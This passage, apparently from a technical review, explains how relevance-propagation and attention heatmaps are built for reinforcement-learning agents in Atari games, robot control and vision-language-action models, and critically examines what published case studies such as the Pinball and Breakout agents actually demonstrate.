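Huber and colleagues also wanted maps that highlight less of the input. They cite a review by Miller, which found that people usually prefer explanations that pick out specific evidence over a list of every cause, and a study by Weitz and colleagues in which ordinary heatmaps were too fine-grained for people to spot the relevant features easily. Other work suggested that game-playing agents rely mainly on whole objects. Huber and colleagues' method, LRP-argmax, borrows an idea from Mopuri and colleagues, who followed only the strongest contributor through each convolutional layer of an image classifier.

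In a DQN with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, it works as follows:

1. The Q-value of the action becomes the starting relevance.
2. The z-plus rule, without biases, carries relevance through the fully connected layers to the third convolutional layer.
3. Each neuron in the third convolutional layer sends all its relevance to the one neuron in the second layer that contributed most to it. The second layer passes relevance to the first in the same way.
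4. The z-plus rule spreads the relevance of each first-layer neuron over the pixels under its filter.

The last step is a compromise, because following only the strongest contributor down to the input would highlight just a few isolated pixels, while colouring the whole patch under each filter would hide which pixels in it mattered.

In the usual Atari network, a neuron in the third convolutional layer draws on a block of 36 by 36 pixels. The argmax steps narrow this to one patch of 8 by 8 pixels in each frame, about 5% of the area. Relevance is still conserved, but a neuron with contributions of 5 and 4.9 passes all its relevance to the first, and a slight change in the frame can shift it all to the second. An object that isn't highlighted on an argmax map may therefore have contributed almost as much as one that is.

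Huber and colleagues compared LRP-argmax with plain z-plus on dueling DQN agents for three games. For Enduro, they chose a frame with cars ahead. The z-plus map marked the cars and the edges of the road, while the argmax map marked only the cars in front of the player. Wang and colleagues' gradient map of the advantage had highlighted roughly the same area as the argmax map in similar situations.

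In Space Invaders, a cannon at the bottom of the screen shoots at a descending grid of aliens and can shelter behind three obstacles. The z-plus map highlighted most of the aliens and all the obstacles. The argmax map highlighted only aliens on the outline of the grid, which the cannon could hit, and none of the obstacles. Huber and colleagues suggested that an optimal strategy might not need the obstacles. In Pacman, the z-plus map covered a huge area of the maze, while the argmax map concentrated on the player's surroundings. Huber and colleagues thought a viewer could tell from the argmax map that the agent would go right.

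They made these comparisons by eye, with one example frame printed for each game. The argmax maps in these frames are more selective, which is almost inevitable under a rule that keeps only the largest contribution and does not show that the maps are more faithful. In Space Invaders, the argmax rule gave the obstacles no relevance, while the other rule gave them some in the same network and frame. Their absence from the argmax map is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored them. Later randomisation tests also showed that the argmax maps were too insensitive to the fully connected layers, where the network distinguishes between actions.

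A simpler way to get a selective map is to compute the z-plus map and show only the highest values, which Huber and colleagues also tried. Showing the top 42 values in Space Invaders gave a picture much like the argmax one, but the same cut-off in Pacman hid the player's position. They preferred argmax because it needs no cut-off tuned to each game, and because cutting values away breaks conservation and makes maps harder to compare. These are fair practical reasons, but a cut-off does ensure that everything hidden scored lower than everything shown, whereas with argmax an input can lose all its relevance by coming a close second inside one neuron.

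### Controllers with signed inputs and outputs

A robot's policy outputs motor torques, whose signs indicate direction, and its inputs include joint angles and velocities, which can also be negative. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) warns against applying explanation methods built for classifiers to such outputs without adapting them. As with Q-values, zero may be the wrong baseline for a torque, so the analyst has to choose a reference value that suits the question. For example, an arm needs a torque well away from zero to hold a weight still, so the holding torque is a better reference than zero for explaining why the arm began to lift.

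Beylier and colleagues also studied a network that controls a simulated human arm. Its outputs determine whether each of 26 muscles increases its activation, decreases it or keeps it constant. An output of zero means no change, so zero is a sensible reference and they kept it. They had used the z-plus rule on games, but switched to the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 because this network's inputs and activations can be negative.

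Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, adapted the z-plus rule instead. In their networks, convolutional layers reduce a camera image to a set of feature points, each a position in the image. Fully connected layers combine these positions with the joint readings and output a torque for every joint. Explaining the whole movement requires adding up the maps for all the torques, but relevances with opposite signs then cancel. For example, if one hidden neuron produces all of a +3 torque at the shoulder and a −3 torque at the elbow, its relevances of 3 and −3 sum to zero, although it controls both joints.

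The remedy is to flip the sign of the weights leading into any negative torque, so that LRP explains the torque's size. The hidden neuron then gets 3 + 3 = 6. The summed map shows how much each input influenced the movement, but no longer in which direction.

Negative inputs need a similar correction if z-plus uses only positive weights. A joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1 to a neuron, but the rule would exclude it because the weight is negative. Kim and Choi flip the signs of both the input and its weight, which leaves the neuron's sum unchanged but makes the weight positive, so the rule includes the contribution. This gives the same result as the form of z-plus given earlier, which includes a contribution when the product of input and weight is positive.

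They also weight the torques, because turning the shoulder moves the hand further than turning the wrist. For each joint, they calculate how far the hand would move if that torque acted alone, divide that distance by the torque, and multiply the joint's map by the result. Since each map starts with the size of the torque, the weighted map in effect divides up the distance the joint would move the hand. The maps therefore explain the network's output combined with a model of the arm, rather than the output alone.

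Kim and Choi trained policies for three simulated tasks (reaching a target, inserting a peg and opening a door) and for a real Baxter robot that had to bring a block in its right hand to its left. In simulated reaching, most feature points lay on the target, but two that seemed unrelated to the task also had high relevance. In door opening, the points that seemed unrelated to the task had higher relevance than the rest. The robot still completed every task. Kim and Choi concluded that a policy can succeed without relying on task-relevant image features.

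Another possible explanation is that some feature points act as constant inputs. A feature point enters the network as coordinates, and LRP relevance depends on an input's size, whether or not the input ever changes. A point fixed on one corner of the desk would have the same coordinates in every frame, and the network could use them as it uses a bias. That point would receive relevance throughout but give the policy no information about where the door was. Measuring how much each point moved, or holding its coordinates fixed while the robot worked, would distinguish between the two explanations.

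Relevance followed a clearer pattern when summed over each sensor. On average the image received about 20% of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter, and the joint and hand readings received the rest. The image's share was high at the first step and then fell, while the share of joint position rose. When the researchers moved the target partway through, the position share dropped suddenly and the image and velocity shares rose before the earlier pattern returned. This fits how they had trained the policies, because the arm started in similar positions whichever trajectory it had to follow, so at first the network could use only the image to choose the right one.

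Kim and Choi found similar trends with two other methods, relative attributing propagation and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive gradients. They multiplied the guided gradients by the inputs to make the comparison fair. This makes the scores comparable, but it also means all three methods depend on the size of the inputs, so their agreement can't rule out an error caused by that dependence.

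### Robots represented as graphs

In *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments*, Taghian Jazi (2022) applies LRP to policies with no image input. The thesis represents a simulated robot as a graph of connected parts and trains a graph neural network that combines each part's features with those of its neighbours. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the policy both for performing the task well and for keeping its actions varied. The policy outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each torque, and the robot uses the mean during evaluation. Taghian Jazi traces each torque's mean back to the parts separately, averages the relevances over 20 episodes and ten training runs, and divides each torque's scores by their maximum. The heatmap has a row for each torque and a column for each body part.

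The torso had the highest relevance for every torque in Walker2D, a robot that walks upright, and for every torque except the back thigh's in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. This is plausible because both robots are rewarded for moving the torso forward. However, relevances that start from signed torques can cancel when averaged over time, just as they do between joints, because a leg's torque swings between positive and negative with each stride.

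To test the scores, Taghian Jazi hid the readings from one body part at a time, or disabled one joint, and compared performance. Hiding the torso or back thigh readings hurt HalfCheetah most, in line with the scores, and Walker2D could not learn at all without its torso readings. Other scores did not match the results. Walker2D's left lower leg had a low score, but hiding its readings noticeably hurt performance. Its left thigh joint had a high score as an action, but the robot did better with that joint disabled.

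These tests trained new policies from scratch under each handicap, using ordinary fully connected networks. They measure how much worse an agent does when it learns without a part, but a trained policy might rely heavily on a reading that a new one could easily do without. Both the successes and the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether LRP described the original policy correctly.

The left thigh result may have an even simpler cause. A joint's importance as an action is calculated by dividing its row of the heatmap by the row's maximum, then averaging the row. A torque therefore scores high if it depends equally on every part and low if it depends on only one, regardless of how it affects the robot's speed. Without the division, each row would add up to the average torque because relevance is conserved, and that isn't a measure of importance either. *Improving explainability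 of deep RL in Robotics* (Taghian, Miwa et al., 2024) presents the approach as a way to reason about how an agent recovers from faults. For that purpose, the scores for observed parts have a clearer meaning than the scores for joints as actions.

### From relevance scores to a picture

For an Atari agent, LRP returns four grids of 84 by 84 numbers, one for each frame in the stack. Lapuschkin and colleagues add the grids together, scale the result by its largest absolute value as usual, and stretch it to the 210 by 160 pixels of the original screen, and each of these steps can change what a viewer sees.

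Adding the grids hides which frame the relevance came from. A moving ball occupies up to four positions in the stack, so the summed map may show a short streak that partly covers empty space in the newest frame. The viewer can't tell whether the network used the ball's current position or its motion. If the rule allows negative relevance, positive and negative scores from different frames can also cancel at the same pixel.

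Scaling by the largest value makes each object's brightness depend on the relevance of the others. If the strongest pixel on the score display has a relevance of 10 and the strongest on the ball has 2, the ball appears at a fifth of full brightness. If the display's relevance drops to zero in the next frame, the ball jumps to full brightness even though its own relevance has not changed. Some programs instead stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In an all-negative map, such as the one for the Q-value of −4 above, this would make the most relevant pixels the darkest.

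Huber and colleagues show relevance from the state value in red and relevance from the advantage in green, so viewers can tell them apart, which a single colour would not allow. The two colours can share a scale or be scaled separately. If the state value contributed 10 units of relevance and the advantage 1, a shared scale would leave the green barely visible, while separate scales would make the two look equally important.

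Adding up relevance over whole objects avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on whether one corrects for object size. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide an object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen area, while Beylier and colleagues use totals without correcting for area. Suppose a ball covers 1% of the screen and gets 10% of the relevance, and a wall of bricks covers 20% and gets 40%. The wall's total is four times the ball's, but after correcting for area, the ball scores 10 and the wall 2. Both summaries are legitimate, but only the uncorrected totals support the claim that the agent relies mostly on the bricks.

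Video requires further processing. The developers of LRP-argmax later made Pacman videos for a user study, adding relevance to the green channel of the game's own colours. Highlights are hard to see on white or bright green objects, which have little or no room for more green. The agent chose an action only once every four frames, so to reduce flicker, the researchers showed each decision's map on one frame and blended it with the previous map on the frames between. If one map highlights a ghost on the left and the next a pellet on the right, the blended frames highlight both at partial brightness, though neither decision's map did. The researchers also displayed the brighter of each pixel's values in two consecutive frames, because the console doesn't draw every object in every frame. This sometimes made pellets show through the ghosts.

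## How attention heatmaps are built from a policy network

An attention heatmap needs a network with an attention module, so researchers usually have to add one before training, whereas relevance propagation can be applied to a network that is already trained. Adding the module can change how well the agent plays, but the heatmap then takes almost no extra computation to produce.

### From weights to a picture

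An agent's convolutional layers turn the frame into a coarse grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the screen. Soft attention, the usual kind, condenses the whole grid into one short summary. For every cell i, the network computes two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. (Value vectors have nothing to do with state values or Q-values.) It also computes a query q, a vector of the same length as the keys, and scores each cell by how well its key matches the query:

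sᵢ = q · kᵢ

The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the module outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Three cells with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they can't all be low, even if nothing on the screen is useful.

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) reduced an Atari screen of 210 by 160 pixels to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with one weight for each patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. They drew the heatmap by blending the grid of weights over the frame, so that heavily weighted regions look bright.

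The heatmap makes the attention weights look more local than they are. Each cell that the module weights already contains information from a block of about 36 by 36 pixels, some 20 times the area of the patch that lights up. One of the layers below the module is also recurrent, so it carries over information from earlier frames, which can spread by one more cell at every step. A bright patch of empty space may therefore reflect an object beside it, or one that was there a moment ago.

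### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose an attention module gives one cell a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. Before weighting, the first cell's value vector would add 0.1 to the score for going left, and the second cell's would add 1.0. After weighting, they contribute 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. The first cell is more than twice as bright on the heatmap, even though the second supplies about four fifths of the score.

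The value vectors can also point in different directions, so that a cell helps one action more than another. If the same two cells would add 0.2 and 0.1 to the score for going right before weighting, they contribute 0.14 and 0.03 after it. The agent goes left because that action scores 0.37, while going right scores 0.17. The brighter cell favours going right by 0.07, and the dimmer one favours going left by 0.27. The network computes the weights before it scores any action, so the heatmap is the same for every action.

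Removing a cell gives yet another result, because the softmax redistributes the removed cell's weight among the remaining cells. Without the first cell, the second gets a weight of 1 and the score for going left rises from 0.37 to 1.0. The first cell contributed a small positive amount, but it also took weight from the second, which would have contributed more.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) compared each attention weight in BERT, a language model, with the length of the weighted vector that entered the sum. Separator tokens, which mark the boundaries between passages, received very large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. This fits the idea that the model puts weight on separators when it has nothing useful to collect. Within a head, vector lengths varied on average by only about 22% around their mean, so the weights were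 a better guide to contribution for most words than for separators. Length doesn't show whether a vector raised or lowered a particular output, and these results may not hold for a game-playing agent.

### An agent that queries the screen

Mott and colleagues placed their module between the part of the network that processes the image and the part that chooses actions, which is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory. At each step, a small network turns the LSTM's previous state into four queries. Each query has its own attention head, which produces one set of weights and one summary of the screen. The LSTM then receives the four summaries, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. Further layers turn its output into action probabilities and a state value.

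Summing the value vectors destroys information about where things are, so every key and value vector also includes 64 numbers encoding position. A query can then match what a cell contains, where it is, or both. The score splits into a "what" part and a "where" part, and a second kind of heatmap colours a region red if content dominated the score and blue if position did. In Enduro, one head mostly used position to weight the area ahead of the car, while another mostly used content to follow the car and the score display.

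On 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of a human player's, compared with 285% for a feedforward network and 45% for an LSTM network, both without attention. Both had more layers for processing images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention module. The attention agent scored far higher than the feedforward network in Amidar (1,139% against 51%) but far lower in Chopper Command (12% against 5,885%) and Tennis (0.7% against 307%). Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the same design scored 547% in Seaquest in the main comparison and 28% in a second experiment.

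The second experiment tested whether the queries need to come from the LSTM. It compared the original agent with two other versions, one using a fixed query and the other using the length of each key. The original did clearly better in five of seven games, tied in Enduro and did far worse than the fixed-query version in Seaquest. So in most of these games, the agent's memory helped determine which parts of the screen got weight, and the same frame can produce different heatmaps depending on what came before it.

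To check the heatmaps, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero, scaled up the rest and let the trained agent play. Its scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent evidently relied little on the faintest cells, although the test can't rule out a moderate loss. The test is less informative about heads with widely spread weights, where few cells fall below the cut-off, and it doesn't show which of the bright cells mattered.

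The researchers also blurred parts of the screen, using the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In Ms. Pac-Man, the regions that affected the action probabilities matched one head, and the regions that affected the state value matched another head, which attended to points further ahead in the maze. The attention weights alone would not have shown this difference, so a viewer who saw only the second head's heatmap could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of the next move.

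### Gates on the feature maps

A simpler design keeps the grid produced by the convolutional layers and multiplies each cell by a number before the fully connected layers. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added such a module to a standard Atari network and trained the network with PPO. The module computes one number per cell and passes it through ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive but has no upper limit. The resulting numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total, and a module with all its internal weights at zero would give every cell about 0.69.

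These gate values are even harder to interpret as importance than softmax weights, because the next layer has separate connections to each cell and can offset a gate of 0.1 with connections ten times as strong.

Nikulin and colleagues drew the heatmap by colouring each cell's entire receptive field, the block of pixels that feeds into it, in proportion to the cell's gate. In their standard network, Sparse, one cell's receptive field covers 18% of the image, so the maps show where the information could have come from but are very coarse. A second version, Dense, used smaller receptive fields to produce sharper maps. It had so many cells that the researchers had to sum them after gating to fit the network into memory.

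They trained five agents of each kind on six games. The table gives mean scores.

| Game | No attention | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The Sparse module seems to lower scores little or not at all, although the scores varied too much to call it an improvement, with a standard deviation of 13,230 in Space Invaders. The Dense agents produced sharper heatmaps but scored lower, most of all in BeamRider. Part of the drop probably came from adding the cells together, because Sparse agents with the same step also did worse in every game. Adding the cells discards their positions. Mott and colleagues had avoided this by attaching the positions to the value vectors, but Nikulin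 and colleagues did not try this.

They also compared the maps with recordings of human players' gaze, which tests how closely the maps resemble human attention rather than how faithful they are. No design was best overall. On one measure, Sparse matched human gaze best in Enduro and worst in Breakout. They reported that every model beat chance, but in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders the Dense maps were on average darker where people looked than on the rest of the screen.

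*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mask-Attention A3C, a network with separate masks for the policy and the state value. After the shared layers, the network splits into two branches. Each branch computes its own mask of numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies its features by the mask and passes the result to its output. The policy mask affects only the action probabilities, which removes an ambiguity in Mott and colleagues' design, but it still covers all the actions at once.

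The values in a mask don't have to sum to a fixed total, so the whole screen can be bright. At the start of a Ms. Pac-Man level, the state-value mask covered the entire maze, and it shrank as the player ate the pellets. Softmax weights spread over the whole maze would have made every cell dim.

Mask-Attention A3C had a higher mean score than plain A3C in four of six games and a lower one in Breakout and BeamRider. The largest gain was in Seaquest, where the mean score rose from 2,728 to 6,702 and only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen. These scores are from the best of five training runs, so they don't measure the difference in a typical run.

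To test the policy mask, Itaya and colleagues replaced each mask value M with 1 − M and let the agent play. Scores fell sharply in every game, including from 640 to 1.8 in Breakout and from 19,213 to 420 in Space Invaders. This shows that the mask affects the computation, but it is weak evidence that the bright regions held the reasons for the agent's actions. If the mask were 0.9 over the ghosts and 0.1 over the walls, inverting it would make the ghosts' features nine times weaker and the walls' nine times stronger. The later layers have never received such inputs, and the stronger wall features could ruin the agent's play by themselves. A fairer test would use a uniform mask or one that dimmed only the bright regions.

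### A branch added after training

In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (2022), Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues avoided any loss of reward by keeping the policy unchanged. They trained a DQN in a simulator to steer a robot around furniture by moving forward, turning left or turning right. They then froze the DQN, connected a second branch to its convolutional layers, and trained this branch to predict which action the DQN would choose. They took the heatmap from this branch.

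Nothing in the branch feeds back into the DQN, so the robot behaves exactly as it did before, and the heatmap doesn't show a step in its decision. The branch shares the DQN's convolutional features but not the layers that turn them into Q-values, so it can arrive at the same action as the DQN for different reasons. If the DQN turned left because of a chair and the branch had learned that a certain stretch of wall usually goes with left turns, the heatmap would highlight the wall.

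The final layer of the branch has one feature map for each of the three actions. Maruyama and colleagues average these maps to make the heatmap, so it mixes evidence for turning left with evidence for turning right. Even so, the average heatmap for left turns was brightest on the left, and the one for right turns was brightest on the right. Changing the direction of the robot's next waypoint while keeping the camera image the same also shifted the bright area.

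They then ran a deletion test, removing the heatmaps' brightest regions from the images and measuring how often the branch still predicted the DQN's original action. The heatmaps did better than random ones and those from VisualBackProp, a method that combines feature maps from several layers. This is good evidence that the heatmaps describe the branch. Testing whether they describe the robot's policy would require running the DQN itself on the altered images.

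### What a bottleneck allows

A heatmap supports the strongest interpretation when the network has a strict bottleneck, where everything the policy takes from the current frame passes through the weighted sum. Mott and colleagues' agent comes close, since its LSTM receives the frame only as four summaries. If a cell's weight is zero in every head, its value vector added nothing to the summaries. A gate of zero also blocks a cell in Nikulin's and Itaya's designs, but a zero on Maruyama and colleagues' map blocks nothing in the DQN.

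A dark cell in the heatmap doesn't show that the agent would ignore an object there. The attention module compares the query with every cell's key, so it processes even the cells that get a low weight. If a ghost appeared in an empty corridor, its key might match the query, and the corridor would immediately become bright in the heatmap. The network may also get the same information from a neighbouring cell that contains part of the same object, or from the LSTM's memory of earlier frames.

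High attention weights support weaker conclusions, even with a bottleneck, because later layers may not use what a bright cell contributed to the summary. A viewer can safely conclude only that the cell's contents had a path to the policy.

### Many heads and layers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent robot policies, take a sequence of tokens as input. These may be words, image patches or placeholders for future actions. In each layer, every attention head computes a query for each token and uses it to weight the information that token receives from other tokens. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore produces 144 sets of weights for every input, which researchers have to reduce to one heatmap.

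The simplest way to combine the heads is to average them. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each, a pattern that neither head produced. Averaging also counts every head equally. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used relevance propagation to score the heads of a transformer and concluded that a few specialised heads contributed most to its predictions, while the rest could be pruned. *GMAR* (2025), a method for image transformers, therefore uses gradients to weight the heads.

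Combining layers is harder, because a token in a high layer no longer stands only for its own patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so a token keeps some of its own information. Rollout allows for this by averaging the attention matrix A, which holds every token's weights, with the identity matrix I:

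Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices through all the layers. Suppose an action token gives patch A a weight of 0.4 in the top layer, and patch A gives patch B a weight of 0.5 in the layer below. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, so this path adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to patch B's score. Patch B's final score is the sum over all such paths.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word and compared the effect with the heatmap. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. But on a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, neither kind of score correlated above 0.13 with the gradients.

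Attention rollout assumes that half of each token's information comes from the residual connection, and it ignores the value vectors and the other layers between the attention modules. It also gives the same map regardless of which output is being explained. Many language models let each token draw only on earlier ones, which biases rollout. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour the first tokens, but when *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted version to a model with image input, the map strongly highlighted the last two patches.

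### Relevance through attention layers

LRP can trace one chosen output back through a transformer, but it needs extra rules because attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, holds the weights fixed and passes relevance only to the value vectors. In the two-cell example, this gives the cells relevances of 0.07 and 0.30, their contributions to the score for going left.

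Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also asked where the weights came from. Their rule gives half of each contribution to the value vector and half to the weight. The value vectors of the two cells receive 0.035 and 0.15, and so do their weights. Relevance Rᵢ at a weight αᵢ then passes through the softmax to the score sᵢ by the rule

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ(Rᵢ − αᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

and from there to the queries and keys. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 result, for example, from scores of 0.85 and 0. The first cell's score then gets a relevance of about −0.08 and the second gets zero. The negative sign makes sense, because a higher score for the first cell would take weight away from the more useful second one. But 0.185 units of relevance entered the softmax and −0.08 came out. AttnLRP assigns the difference to a hidden bias, so the inputs' relevances need not add up to the output.

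The result also depends on details that don't affect the network's behaviour. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, but the relevances become about −0.17 and 0.09. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for multiplication. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24 in any order, but splitting relevance equally at each step gives them 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first.

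AttnLRP still did well in tests by Achtibat and colleagues, who compared how a vision transformer's confidence changed when they removed the most relevant image patches first and when they removed the least relevant first. AttnLRP scored 6.19, rollout 1.31 and random maps 0.01. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same gamma rule in the linear layers, and only 2.53 without it. For this image classifier, the gamma rule made far more difference than AttnLRP's new treatment of attention.

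You et al. found that the simpler method, CP-LRP, can even be better than AttnLRP. They compared the relevance of each word in a sentiment classifier with the effect of removing that word. On one dataset the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on another the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. *Revisiting LRP* points out that such methods also leave out the encoding of each token's position and so break conservation. All these results come from classifiers and language models, and a policy may depend much more on position than a sentiment classifier does.

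### Robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the same kinds of heatmap can be built for them, usually from how strongly action tokens attend to image patches. These models often predict a sequence of movements at once, and *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the actions within a sequence consistently attended to the same image and language tokens. A heatmap from such a model therefore reveals little about why one movement in the sequence differs from the next.

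Researchers turn attention weights into heatmaps in different ways. *LatBot* (2025) takes the weights from the last word of the instruction and gives every patch above the average the same colour. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages the weights over heads, layers, 16 action queries and ten steps of the process that generates the movement. It then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames, discards negative results, scales and clips the rest, and raises it to the power of 0.6, which turns a value of 0.1 into 0.25. The final map shows only where a frame's weights exceed the reference average, so a dark region may well have a high weight. For example, if the policy always gives the gripper a high weight, the subtraction can make it disappear from the map.

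*ATA* (2026) averages the attention heads of a single layer and uses the resulting heatmap to mask the camera image that the model receives, so the heatmap affects what the robot does. This effect doesn't make the heatmap a better explanation of the decision the model would have made with the original image.

Several recent papers report that the weights are highest on parts of the image relevant to the task. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that highly weighted patches in two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, overlapped with the robot and the objects it was handling. In a task with two stages, the weight moved from a stove to the pot that the robot had to put on it. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) compared policies with different training targets on two example images. Some of the better policies concentrated more weight on relevant objects, which the paper suggests may be a reason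 for their success.

*WorldGuide* (2026) says its maps demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" because they give little weight to walls, countertops and background clutter. But low weights on the clutter in these scenes don't show what would happen with different clutter. A new object that resembled the target might match the queries and draw weight away from the target. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that measuring an input's contribution to success requires changing that input and following the effects through the robot's later observations and actions. For distractors, that would mean placing new objects in the scene and counting how often the robot still completes the task.

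## Case reports: what heatmaps have shown about trained agents, and how often the claims were tested

Much of what researchers say heatmaps reveal about agents comes from case reports, in which someone trains an agent, draws heatmaps of its decisions and describes what it seems to have learned. Two of the best known are by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used LRP on DQN agents playing Video Pinball and Breakout. Such reports combine what the maps showed, what the researchers inferred and any other evidence they had, and their strength depends mostly on that other evidence.

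### Pinball without flippers

The Pinball agent outscored human players, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. Early in a game, relevance lay on the ball, a pipe at the top right, and a row of icons at the bottom of the screen. Later it moved to a pipe at the top left.

The researchers then looked at how the agent played and found that it controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. It steered the ball through the right-hand pipe four times, which earned an extra ball, then sent it through the left-hand pipe repeatedly, scoring each time. A physical machine would probably have ended play on that ball after a few strong pushes, but the agent stayed within the video game's limit on nudging.

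The recorded play confirms the main finding, since a viewer who knows what to look for can see that the flippers do nothing. It doesn't confirm the further inference that the agent used the icons to count its passes. An icon changes with each pass, and the icons stopped receiving relevance after the fourth. But the screen also flashes white at that moment, and the network may have responded to the flash. One could freeze the icons after two passes and see whether the agent made extra passes, but the paper reports no such test.

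Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that heatmaps made the Pinball agent's strategy evident from a single game, while an observer without them would have needed to watch many more. That is plausible, although a log of the agent's actions would also have shown whether it ever used the flippers. Huber and colleagues suggest that a good strategy in Space Invaders might not need the obstacles, but they never removed the obstacles to check. Both claims began with something the heatmap did not highlight, and only the Pinball claim has other evidence to support it.

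### How relevance in Breakout moved during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six agents on Breakout for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved every network after each epoch. They gave all the saved networks the same frames from a fully trained agent's game, half from early in the game and half from late. They then computed each object's relative relevance, which is its share of the frame's total relevance divided by its share of the area. Dividing by the frame's total matters because better-trained networks predict higher Q-values, which makes their total relevance higher.

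Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and relevance on the paddle followed a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel, defined as any gap in the leftmost or rightmost column of bricks, began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. The researchers interpreted this sequence as the agents learning a strategy in stages, first following the ball, then controlling the paddle, and finally digging through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The agents' play supports this interpretation, since they started digging tunnels after roughly 40 epochs.

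The match in timing is good evidence that the curves follow a real change in the networks, and six runs are more than most case reports offer. It is weaker evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel. The maps are computed from the highest Q-value, which may consist mostly of state value. A network that had learned only that a broken wall means many points to come would also put relevance on the gap, even if it had no plan for getting the ball there.

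The maps are also coarse. In the shrunken frame the network receives, a column of bricks is about four pixels wide, and the first-layer filters are eight pixels wide. Because the w² rule ignores pixel values, relevance on a tunnel may come from the bricks beside it. Atrey and colleagues later moved the tunnel and found that the highlights did not reliably move with it, although they used other heatmap methods and an A2C agent.

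Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradient maps of the same networks. These maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself and never gave the tunnel any weight. The researchers concluded that LRP gives the clearer picture, but the two methods measure different things, so both maps may be accurate. The claim that the network "focuses on" the tunnel therefore depends on using LRP.

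The researchers also used these curves to compare network designs. A network with two convolutional layers began to place relevance on the ball and paddle about five epochs later than the standard network with three, but ended with more relevance on the tunnel. Another network, with three convolutional layers but one fully connected layer instead of two, placed relevance on the ball and paddle very early, never placed much on the tunnel, and missed one ball in four. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the convolutional layers detect objects and the later layers use them to choose actions. However, the network with two convolutional layers also had fewer filters and half as many hidden neurons, so its depth may not explain the differences.

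The size of the replay memory, the store of past moments from which a DQN learns, also affected how relevance shifted to the tunnel. With room for 50,000 moments instead of the usual 1 million, relevance moved there earlier and more gradually, and less of it ended up there. With room for 5 million, it moved later and more abruptly, and more of it ended up there. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a large memory keeps clumsy early games for longer but also holds more of the skilled later ones. Deleting the early games from a large memory would test this explanation.

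One of their measures, which needs no heatmap, is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values divided by the highest. In a fully trained network, this ratio stayed near zero for most of the game and jumped when a falling ball came low enough that the agent had to act. The choice of action hardly matters between those moments, so researchers could use the ratio to pick which frames to explain.

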